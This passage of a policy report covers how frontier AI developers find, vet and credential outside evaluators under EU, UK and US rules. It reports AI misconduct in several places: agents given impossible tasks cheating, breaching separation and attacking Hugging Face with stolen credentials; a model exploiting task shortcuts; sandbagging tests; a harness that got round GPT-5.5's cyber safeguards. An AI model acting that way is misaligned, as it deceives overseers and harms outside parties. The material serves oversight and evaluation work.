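To get this result, the broker has to compare whole sets of pairs. Suppose it scores the fit of each suitable pair out of ten and gives B with X a nine, A with X an eight and B with Y a seven. If it approves the highest-scoring pair first, it matches B with X and repeats the original mistake. But A with X and B with Y score 15 together, against nine for B with X alone. The broker also needs a minimum score, because otherwise it could increase the number of pairs by including evaluators that aren't good enough.

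The broker improved the result for A because the right evaluator existed but had gone to the wrong developer. It couldn't do the same for C. If it ignored Z's contract, it could make three pairs, but C's evaluator would have a reason to be lenient. Missing expertise would be just as hard to fix. If X knew only cyber risk, A would also be left without an evaluator, and somebody would have to train a new one or search more widely, for instance through a public call like the EU's. The broker could still tell funders which specialists were in short supply.

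Some evaluators can work for more than one developer, as SecureBio has for OpenAI and Anthropic. If an evaluator can examine two developers' models in turn, the developers don't need a broker to share it. A broker is most valuable when several developers need the same specialists at once. Nobody has published how often this happens with frontier models, but it would happen more if developers barred embedded evaluators from working for their competitors, as Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed.

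B also has little reason to cooperate, because it would give up its best evaluator for a slightly worse one to benefit A, which may be a competitor. Under Singapore's rules, B could ignore the suggestion and hire X anyway. A voluntary broker might persuade B by finding dates that let X serve both developers, or by reserving X for B's next model. If B still refused, only a body that could assign evaluators, such as a regulator or lottery organiser, could keep X free for A.

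## What do accreditation, registers and audit laws tell a developer about an evaluator?

Brokers and developers that search on their own have to find out whether an evaluator can do what it claims. A credential could save them this work, because one trusted body would examine the evaluator and everyone else could rely on the result.

At the end of 2026, a developer can learn fairly little about an evaluator from its credentials. California's future register will show that an auditor has filled in a form and must follow rules of conduct. Accreditation shows that an organisation has sound procedures for a defined kind of work. None of the main schemes directly tests whether an evaluator can find a dangerous ability in a frontier model.

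### Four kinds of credential

| Credential | Who checks whom | Against what | What a failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A public agency lists an organisation | The information the law asks for, and sometimes rules of conduct | Removal from the list, and the right to work if the law requires registration |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body assesses an organisation | A published standard, for a stated scope of work | Suspension, a narrower scope or withdrawal |
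| Personal certification | A professional body examines an individual | A syllabus, experience and usually a code of ethics | The title |
| Adherence to a voluntary standard | The evaluator checks itself | A standard it has chosen to follow | Reputation |

These credentials can't replace one another, because an accredited firm may send a beginner and a certified individual may work for a firm with careless security.

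Shea Brown, who heads the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients can't tell which evaluators are able to do the work. They see impressive LinkedIn profiles but don't know whether the person has ever done such work, so large companies call one of a few well-known names. Fathom wants accreditation for both organisations and individuals, and says existing credentials often prove very little. It has an interest in the matter because it sponsored one of the Californian laws described below.

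An evaluator could also have to pay damages if a system passes its evaluation and later causes harm, but nobody knows how much. It is largely unsettled whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the system would be liable. Fathom argues that this uncertainty discourages new evaluators from entering the field.

### Accreditation step by step

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures through which a company controls its AI work. ISO/IEC 42001 describes what such a system should contain. Accreditation bodies use 42006 to check audit firms, which use 42001 to check developers' management systems.

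Suppose a small audit firm wants accreditation. The details vary by country, but the process usually runs as follows:

1. The firm applies to an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, and states the scope it wants.
2. Assessors read its procedures. They look at how it chooses auditors, decides how long an audit should take and handles complaints. They also check that it doesn't certify systems it helped to design.
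3. They visit its office, interview staff and inspect records that show its auditors know enough about AI.
4. They watch its auditors at work with a real client.
5. The firm corrects any shortcomings, and people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit it.
6. The accreditation body publishes the scope and returns at intervals. It can suspend the firm, narrow its scope or withdraw the accreditation.

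Assessors who watch a real audit get some direct evidence of skill, but only of skill in auditing a management system. Such an audit might check that a developer has named someone to approve each release and that this person did so. A developer with orderly procedures but poor tests could pass it and still release a model that helps people make weapons.

ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, comes closer to what evaluators such as SecureBio do. Accreditation under it normally covers particular tests or types of test. The laboratory has to show that its methods suit their purpose, estimate the uncertainty of its results and employ competent people. Where possible, it also has to compare its results with those of other laboratories, often through proficiency testing, in which several laboratories test the same sample.

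The standards for laboratory tests and management system audits don't fit some evaluation work. For example, when METR reviews a developer's risk report, it is judging an argument.

### What an assessor could see, and what they would miss

If a laboratory sought accreditation for a test of 200 biology questions, an assessor could use *Best Practice*, which the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, and lists failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes.

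Following its rule of thumb, the laboratory might use five questions for early experiments, 145 for adjusting its prompts and the last 50 for the result. The assessor could check the records to see that nobody used those 50 too early. If the model answered 40 of them correctly, the laboratory should report a score of 80% with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points at 95% confidence, which the assessor could also check.

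Without these protections, a laboratory could make a model look more capable than it is by adjusting its prompts on the final questions. It could also make a chance difference between two models look important by reporting "80%" without a margin of error.

But the laboratory could do everything correctly and still measure the wrong thing, such as a model's textbook knowledge when the danger is that the model could help a novice fix a failed experiment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to justify what a test measures, and an assessor with the right expertise could challenge a weak justification. An assessor who knew laboratories but not virology would probably check only that the justification existed.

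Proficiency testing could measure skill more directly. An organiser could train a model to insert a security flaw in response to a hidden phrase, give it to several evaluators and see who found the problem. This would test how well evaluators find known types of fault, but it would show less about their ability to find new dangers, because the organiser can plant only faults it has thought of. Evaluators would also need equal access and time, or their results would partly reflect those differences as well as their skill.

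### AEF-1, a standard evaluators set for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of independent evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. It covers the evaluator's independence from the developer, access to what the evaluator needs, and disclosure of how the evaluation took place. The Forum's founding members include METR and Transluce, but membership alone doesn't show that a particular evaluation met the standard.

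Unlike the ISO standards, AEF-1 concerns the conditions of an evaluation more than the competence of the evaluator, so a skilled team could fail to meet the standard because the developer gave it only four days. Evaluators can also cite its figure of 20 business days when negotiating with developers.

Evaluators adopt AEF-1 voluntarily. No accreditation body inspects their work against it, no regulator can fine them for breaking it, and a developer can refuse its conditions and hire someone else. But readers can judge a result more fairly if the evaluator states which conditions the evaluation failed to meet. AEF-1 is therefore most useful when an evaluator applies it to each evaluation separately, rather than claiming it for all its work.

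### What the laws require

| Law | Status | Who may audit | Who picks the auditor | Who can remove one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 | Registered auditors, for audits the law covers | The company, as the law assigns no one | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Any auditor; the state can designate some as having special expertise | The company, if it wants an audit | The same agency can end a designation |
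| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; annual audits from 2028 | An independent third party | The developer | The developer, by hiring someone else |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No annual audit duty | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill before House committees | Licensed organisations judge a developer's safety framework; auditors check compliance | The developer brings in the compliance auditor | A Commerce Department official would oversee the licensed organisations |

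#### California's register

California's AB 1405 will create a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes a check on whether a developer followed the safety framework that California requires it to publish, but probably not a test of how well a model answers virology questions, which examines the model rather than the company's controls.

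An auditor registers by giving its name, contact details, certifications, the California laws it audits against and a description of up to 500 words. It must also supply its operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It may redact trade secrets. Nobody has to test the auditor before it joins, and the state must say on the register that a listing is not an endorsement.

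Under the conduct rules, the people assigned to an audit must together have the skills it requires, and an auditor can't examine its own work. A firm may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was a company employee with an important role in what is being audited. Staff may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from working for the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final law allows them to move there as soon as the audit ends.

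Auditors have to describe the limits of their work, including any important gaps in their access or evidence, which could reveal that a developer withheld records. But the law only requires them to give the report to the company they audited, so another developer choosing an auditor might never see an example of its work.

The agency may investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor after giving it notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. The agency must keep these reports and share them with other state bodies when enforcement requires it. The reports aren't among the information it must publish, so an auditor with several unresolved complaints could look the same to a developer as one with none.

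The law partially exempts licensed accountants by treating them as meeting its independence and competence rules if they follow their profession's standards. California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. A licence alone doesn't show that an accountant can judge whether an AI monitoring system works, although the profession's standards require competence and accountants have long experience of weighing evidence and documenting conclusions.

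#### From a safety licence to a voluntary designation

SB 813 adds a more selective credential, the "independent verification organisation". An auditor would earn it by showing expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing methods to measure them. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must describe their qualifications and methods and provide documents that let the agency check their claims. The agency has until 2028 to decide what counts as enough.

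The credential lost much of its legal effect as the bill moved through the legislature. One early version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let approved organisations certify models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

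A later version would have created a state commission to write safety standards. *SB 813* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes two levels, one for legal compliance and another for systems that go well beyond it. Lawmakers dropped the commission and both levels in August. The agency will now approve auditors who have no state safety standard to apply, although it must convene working groups to help identify standards.

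The rule on money also changed. An August draft barred a designated organisation from any financial dependence on the company under assessment. The final criteria bar only operational or management dependence outright. They allow payment at market rates if it doesn't depend on the result, but the agency should consider whether financial ties affect the organisation's judgement.

Companies don't have to use designated organisations or undergo audits. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the system as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. The designation will matter only if developers, customers, insurers or courts come to value it.

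The agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons including false statements, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Designated organisations will report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. A developer could learn more from these reports than from California's register, unless redactions remove the useful parts.

#### Illinois and New York

Illinois has gone further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual third-party compliance audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls its law the first in the United States to require them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for major later modifications. Its heavier duties apply only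 to large developers.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer hires its own auditor. The law therefore guarantees an outside audit but changes little about how developers and auditors are matched. A developer unhappy with a strict auditor could presumably choose another the following year.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. New York's RAISE Act still relies mainly on disclosure, and Morrison Foerster contrasts it with the Illinois law because it doesn't require annual audits. An Illinois audit can show whether a company did what the law and its own policies required, but a company that followed a weak safety policy could still get a clean report.

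#### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would separate these two questions. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, licensed verification organisations would judge whether each very large frontier developer's framework could adequately reduce catastrophic risk. Each large developer would also bring in an auditor to certify that it followed its own framework. A conventional auditor might certify compliance well, but judging whether a framework is adequate requires someone who understands how frontier models can cause catastrophes.

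A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee the verification organisations, and would have 180 days to write the licensing rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). That is a short time to decide how an organisation should prove such expertise. California has given its agency more than a year to develop criteria for a voluntary scheme.

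The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on whether auditors remain independent of AI companies, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. These reports could reveal market-wide problems that checks on individual auditors would miss.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. The House referred it to committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending. Until Congress passes it, no evaluator can hold this licence.

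### What governments have done about qualifications

In June 2026, the EU's AI Office began seeking advice on independence and qualification requirements for external evaluators of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announced an online workshop on the subject, provisionally for 15 July. The requirements would support the EU's code of practice, which already contains some qualification rules. The call included no draft requirements and no date for adopting any.

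The AI Office chose participants for their experience in high-quality evaluations, their record of "thought leadership" (which could include prominent white papers), or both. These criteria make sense for a discussion, where a good critic may be as useful as a good tester, but they would be a poor basis for licensing someone to test a model for biological risk.

The workshop had a simpler application for members of the AI Office's Network of Evaluators who worked on its topic. People or groups joined the network by agreeing to do so when they took part in one of two earlier workshops, so a developer shouldn't treat membership as proof of competence. The workshop did not cover the requirements for independent experts whom the European Commission may appoint to evaluate a model.

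In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025, the UK government compared certifying or registering professionals, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting firms. It considered the first option the most promising place to start. To help build the profession, it planned a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information that assurance providers need. None of this yet gives developers a way to check whether an evaluator is licensed.

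A skills framework could help specialists who work alone or move between organisations, but it would be less informative about work that depends on a team. For example, certifying a virologist and a prompting specialist separately wouldn't show that they could run a good evaluation together.

The July guidance comes from an international network of institutes and governments with ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU and Singapore. The network wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators but set no qualifications for them. The guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade automatically, and mainly existing tests of what a model can do.

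The guidance doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, agents that carry out long tasks, studies of how much a model helps people, or measurements of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out designing new tests and interpreting results. These exclusions include much of the work for which frontier developers use METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio. The network expects new evaluators to begin with automated tests, so the document is a reasonable introduction to evaluation, but following it wouldn't qualify someone for the harder work it leaves out.

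### Would early accreditation do more harm than good?

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 partly because it thought the field was too young. It feared that the state would favour particular methods before anyone knew which worked best. It also complained that the August draft did not require applicants to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, recognised accreditation or an independent check of their methods.

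Its members could face pressure to pay for audits, so they have a reason to want delay. The final law addresses part of the complaint by requiring evidence of qualifications, but it sets no minimum experience. The two objections are also in tension, because if the methods are too immature for a state to judge, they are probably too immature for an accreditation body to validate rigorously. Requiring a record of similar work would also keep out newcomers who might develop better methods.

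The fear that accreditation will fix bad methods in place is well founded. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Fathom that clear standards don't exist, so she works with the client to define a good result for each evaluation. Without clear standards, an accreditation body may check only that an evaluator follows its own procedure, which would reward evaluators for consistently following a poor one.

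Accreditation could also favour the tests that are easiest to standardise. The international network warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score instead of what they want to measure, yet its guidance starts with automated tests. If accreditation started there too, the first accredited evaluators of AI models might be those whose tests reveal the least about deception or sabotage. Tests also stop being useful when the best models all score near the top, and an accredited laboratory then needs a new one. Some accreditation bodies allow a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory change methods within agreed limits without a fresh assessment each time.

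As with security rules, the cost would be higher for small specialists relative to their size, because a group of four needs many of the same written procedures, internal checks and outside assessments as a large firm. California's registration fee should be a smaller obstacle, because it can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The accountants' exemption may matter more. Large accounting firms already have systems that satisfy their profession's rules, while a research non-profit would have to meet the new requirements directly.

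None of these schemes has yet kept anyone from testing frontier models, and the present system also favours evaluators that developers already know. A small evaluator that proved its skill in an open proficiency test could win work from a developer that had never heard of it. Accreditation would help such a group if it covered one narrow task, such as finding sabotage in coding models, and didn't require the group to handle every kind of evaluation.

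Waiting for perfect methods would have drawbacks too. Anthropic argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew which standards to use, and that building trial versions of a testing system was the way to find out. By June 2026 its chief executive wanted the law to require testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Such a law can't work until someone decides who is qualified. Accreditation for particular tasks, with an expiry date, would let governments begin without committing to today's methods for long.

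A developer can use accreditation to shorten its checks on how an evaluator keeps records, handles complaints and protects confidential material. It still needs to ask who would do the work and what similar faults they have found before. If it has time, it could give those people an old model with a fault it already knows about and see whether they find it.

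## What happens when no available evaluator has the expertise?

A developer that can't find a qualified evaluator can usually release its model anyway. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows this if the developer searches early. The developer must also treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough.

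A search for an evaluator can fail because nobody has the skills, because the few people who do are busy, or because they reject the developer's terms. Training more people would help with a shortage of skills, but it wouldn't fix contract terms that qualified evaluators refuse to accept.

### The EU's rule on failed searches

The rule is in Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models. Developers that sign the code must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must test the model themselves and have qualified independent evaluators test it too.

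There are two exemptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or one that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant tests, apart from small differences that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other change that would make the new model more dangerous. This would exempt many minor updates, but not a model that is clearly better at biology when the risk being assessed is biological weapons.

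The other exemption is for a developer that fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as one example of an early search, so a developer could probably also satisfy the rule by approaching evaluators directly. The AI Office's invitation to its summer 2026 workshop sought advice on evaluators' qualifications rather than an evaluator for a particular model, so it was not this kind of call.

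After a failed search, the developer must take the additional uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code doesn't specify how much this uncertainty should count. A developer whose own tests put the model just below a dangerous level could treat the model as having reached that level and add stronger safeguards. Or it could mention the uncertainty in one sentence and release the model as planned, which would follow the rule's wording but not its purpose.

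The search for an evaluator has to start well before the release. A call for evaluators lasting 20 business days, followed by an evaluation of the same length, takes eight weeks, not counting the time needed to choose an evaluator and negotiate a contract. Developers that now give evaluators only a couple of weeks' notice would have to start much earlier.

#### Who qualifies, and what they should get

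An outside evaluator qualifies if it has significant expertise in the risk, has the skill and experience to test models, and protects information properly. If it needs confidential material, it must also agree to keep that material secret.

Appendix 3.4 gives three examples of what qualifies a member of an evaluation team as an expert. The first is a relevant PhD, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience. The second is having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used. The third is three years of directly relevant work, or equivalent experience if the field is new. A person needs only one of these, but the team as a whole must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk.

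In return, the developer owes the evaluator:

- adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its internal workings;
- relevant information, such as the system prompt, training data and earlier test results;
- enough time, for which the code considers at least 20 business days appropriate in most cases;
- enough computing power and engineering support to repeat tests and fix faults in them.

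To keep the tests private, the code also forbids the developer to store or analyse the evaluator's questions and the model's answers without permission.

### Could a developer make its search fail?

A developer could open a public call for 20 business days but offer five days of testing, a small fee and no right to publish. If every good evaluator declined, the developer could then claim the exemption.

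Parts of Appendix 3.5 would help a developer that wanted to claim no qualified evaluator was available. The appendix sets no minimum fee, doesn't define "early", and leaves room for argument about which security measures are "appropriate". It also doesn't give evaluators the right to publish their results. SecureBio doesn't let developers redact results to hide an unfavourable finding, so it would have to turn down a contract that gave the developer a full veto over publication. The developer could then report that a leading biosecurity evaluator had refused the job.

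But five days of testing would rarely count as adequate time under Appendix 3.4. The code's rules are also meant to be interpreted in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing serious risks. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues add in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Signatories report their risk assessments to the AI Office, which could ask why a search failed. A developer whose search failed because it made an unreasonable offer should therefore not get the exemption.

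A developer might succeed with a subtler version, such as requiring every evaluator to have its own secure building and defending this on security grounds. The AI Office could detect this by comparing the developer's terms with those the same evaluators had accepted elsewhere. Developers could make the comparison easier by publishing the terms of each call.

These checks need staff, and when the code came out, its chairs warned that the AI Office needed many more skilled people. They endorsed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

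### Expertise differs from one risk to the next

Biology requires practical laboratory knowledge that textbooks rarely contain, such as why an experiment failed and how to rescue it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test targets this kind of knowledge, which general biology tests miss. In the company documents Epoch AI examined, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A generalist can run such a test, but only a specialist can write a good one or judge what a high score means.

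A virologist can't stand in for a missing chemistry expert. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of one of Anthropic's assessments, only three experts gave feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons. With so few experts, one person's blind spot can affect the whole conclusion.

Cybersecurity evaluators need to know how to break into systems and build a realistic network for the model to attack. Their results are often easy to check because an attack either works or fails, but keeping the model inside the test environment can be harder.

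Much knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so a private evaluator may lack the clearance needed to check whether a model's answer is correct. Government specialists are the obvious choice for this work, although they can publish little about what they find.

No established profession studies hidden misbehaviour by AI models, such as deception or sabotage. An evaluator has to design situations in which the model might misbehave, then work out why it acted as it did. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from Apollo Research, which tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores might cause it to lose abilities or not be released. The model still answered correctly, but the answers alone would have been too reassuring, because in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised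 a test of its alignment.

Testing for harmful manipulation requires another skill, running experiments on how people's beliefs and behaviour change. OpenAI's published list of outside evaluators for Astra included none for manipulation or nuclear weapons. The list doesn't show whether OpenAI looked for any, or whether a government tested for these risks in secret.

### Why subject knowledge is no longer enough

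When models mostly answered questions, a subject expert could write the questions and judge the answers. Many models now work as agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Their performance depends partly on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it recover from mistakes. An evaluator with a poor harness may wrongly conclude that a model can't do a task.

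In its playbook, OpenAI cites a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had models attack simulated computer networks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the highest budget, so the models could have done better with more resources.

The critique of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 assessment raises a similar concern about a biological design task. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model was limited to one million tokens, worth about $50. The critics estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They agree with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of the danger threshold, but want the company to repeat the task with larger budgets for the model.

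Testing safeguards also takes engineering. The AI Security Institute's experts found a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, then used a coding agent to build a harness that applied the method throughout long exchanges. The harness got prohibited material from the model across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A tester who typed one request at a time might have thought the safeguards were much stronger.

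Evaluators also have to check how a model got its score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some of them by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable because many customers use Codex, but an evaluator that used only Codex would rely heavily on OpenAI's choices. The playbook also doesn't specify how evaluators should test for misalignment, although a harness can affect those results too.

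Few people can write a virology test and also build the software an AI agent needs to take it. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* (2026) describes a team that combines virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. An evaluator with only one of these skills might seem qualified and still produce a misleading result.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was demanding even for experienced evaluators. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

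The incident began when OpenAI gave the agents a faulty test, a set of exercises in attacking software called ExploitGym. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could contact agents OpenAI had meant to keep separate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

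The investigators received these messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens. If all 1,300 were that long, one person would need about 70 years of full-time work to read them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators often had to accept their conclusions because the evidence was too difficult to check by hand.

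Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later described the agents' work as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

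A more troubling problem was that about 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them about the behaviour of its own copies. A model from another developer would have provided a useful check. OpenAI might not have wanted to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

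Time and data made a large difference. During the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They didn't get a much broader set until the third visit. It included transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they showed those signs. To check the set's coverage, the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

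Wijk and colleagues credit OpenAI with sharing more data when asked. Their basic account of the attack is probably sound, but their explanation of the agents' motives deserves more caution because it relies heavily on examples that an unreliable model selected and summarised.

The investigation covered seven agreed questions, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. More time would have helped the investigators check the AI agents' work, but they could not examine the causes without OpenAI's agreement.

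### SecureBio and the value of a narrow job

SecureBio's review of one chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a much smaller task. It covers only chemical and biological weapons, so SecureBio doesn't need experts in cybersecurity or hidden misbehaviour.

One disclosure from the August report shows why specialist knowledge matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic let contractors talk to its models while its biological weapons filters were off. Anthropic later used one of its own models to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both peaceful and harmful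 uses.

Any competent data analyst could examine how Anthropic searched the conversations, but deciding whether an ambiguous conversation gave useful help to someone building a weapon requires a biologist. A biosecurity reviewer might also recognise a dangerous request that the model had failed to flag, as long as Anthropic also shared a sample of the unflagged conversations.

The critics of the Mythos 5.1 assessment recommend that an outside reviewer get all the confidential data behind Anthropic's conclusion and answers to follow-up questions. They cite an earlier SecureBio report on Anthropic as an example. Such a review would still depend on tests that Anthropic designed.

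The same critics found that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical or biological risks for Mythos 5.1, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to examine for other risks. Anthropic already knew of a suitable specialist, SecureBio, so a lack of expertise alone can't explain the gap. SecureBio may have been busy, or Anthropic may not have asked.

### How much work the field can take on

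Money for evaluators is growing faster than the number of specialists. METR announced roughly $71 million in commitments in August 2026, compared with the $13.6 million in contributions it received in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six people it has placed at Anthropic are more than a tenth of its workforce.

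Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. It mainly tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, so its growth adds little capacity to test for biological weapons or sabotage risks. Kevin Werbach, who heads a research centre on accountable AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the evaluators as a group were "not robust enough right now".

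The number of specialists an evaluator has limits how many jobs it can take on. Suppose an evaluator has six specialists who work in two teams of three. If each job takes a team 20 business days and each person works 230 days a year, each team can finish 11 jobs a year, so the evaluator can complete at most 22.

The real number would be lower, because the calculation leaves no time for negotiating contracts, building new tests or publishing results. Release dates also cluster. If three developers want an evaluation in the same month, one of them has to wait or go without, even if both teams are free the month after.

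The chairs of the EU code assumed that its rules for the most advanced models would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If each company released one substantially new model a year and needed a separate outside evaluation for each of the four main risks, there would be 20 to 60 evaluations a year. Six people could just about manage 20, but only if they were experts in all four subjects and the releases were evenly spread. Some models will be exempt, while companies that release several new models a year will need more evaluations.

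### Ways to fill a gap

If the skills exist but no single organisation has them all, a joint team is probably the best remedy. A biosecurity group could design the scenarios and judge the results while an engineering group built the harness. METR did something similar on a small scale when it brought in a Redwood researcher for the Hugging Face investigation. The developer would have to screen two organisations instead of one, and the two would have to agree on who controls the final report. But a joint team can't solve a shortage of specialists' time, because it takes specialists away from both groups' other work.

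When few specialists are available, a narrower question makes better use of them. METR (2026) examined only the section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A clear verdict on one important question may be more useful than a superficial review of the whole report. But a developer might choose a question that is easy to answer, or one that steers the evaluator away from a weakness. The evaluator should therefore help choose the question and list in its report the important questions it left out.

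Governments could lend experts, especially for nuclear risks. The EU code lets small and medium-sized developers ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, although the office doesn't have to provide it. The code's chairs praised the UK AI Security Institute for recruiting leading specialists by approaching them directly, hiring quickly and paying much more than governments usually do. Some of the recruits came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such hiring brings scarce experts into public service but doesn't increase the total number of experts, and an expert on loan to an evaluator can't run the government's own tests at the same time.

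Training adds to the supply of evaluators, but slowly. If three years of relevant work is a fair measure of expertise, someone who enters the field at the end of 2026 will be ready at the end of 2029. Developers have had reason to expect the need for specialists since 2023, when Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* reported that this kind of testing took a great deal of time and specialist knowledge. The quickest route is probably to recruit virologists and security professionals and pair them with experienced evaluators. New teams could practise on released models, where a mistake wouldn't delay a launch or leave a serious risk unexamined.

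When none of this works in time, the developer should state publicly that no outside evaluator assessed the risk. A useful statement would describe the search and the terms offered, give the reasons evaluators declined, and explain what the developer changed because of the added uncertainty. Otherwise readers have to spot what is missing from a long report, as critics of the Mythos 5.1 assessment did. A statement can't replace an evaluation, and a developer could publish the same statement with every model. Regulators and customers could then ask what the developer had done since the last release to find an evaluator or help train one.

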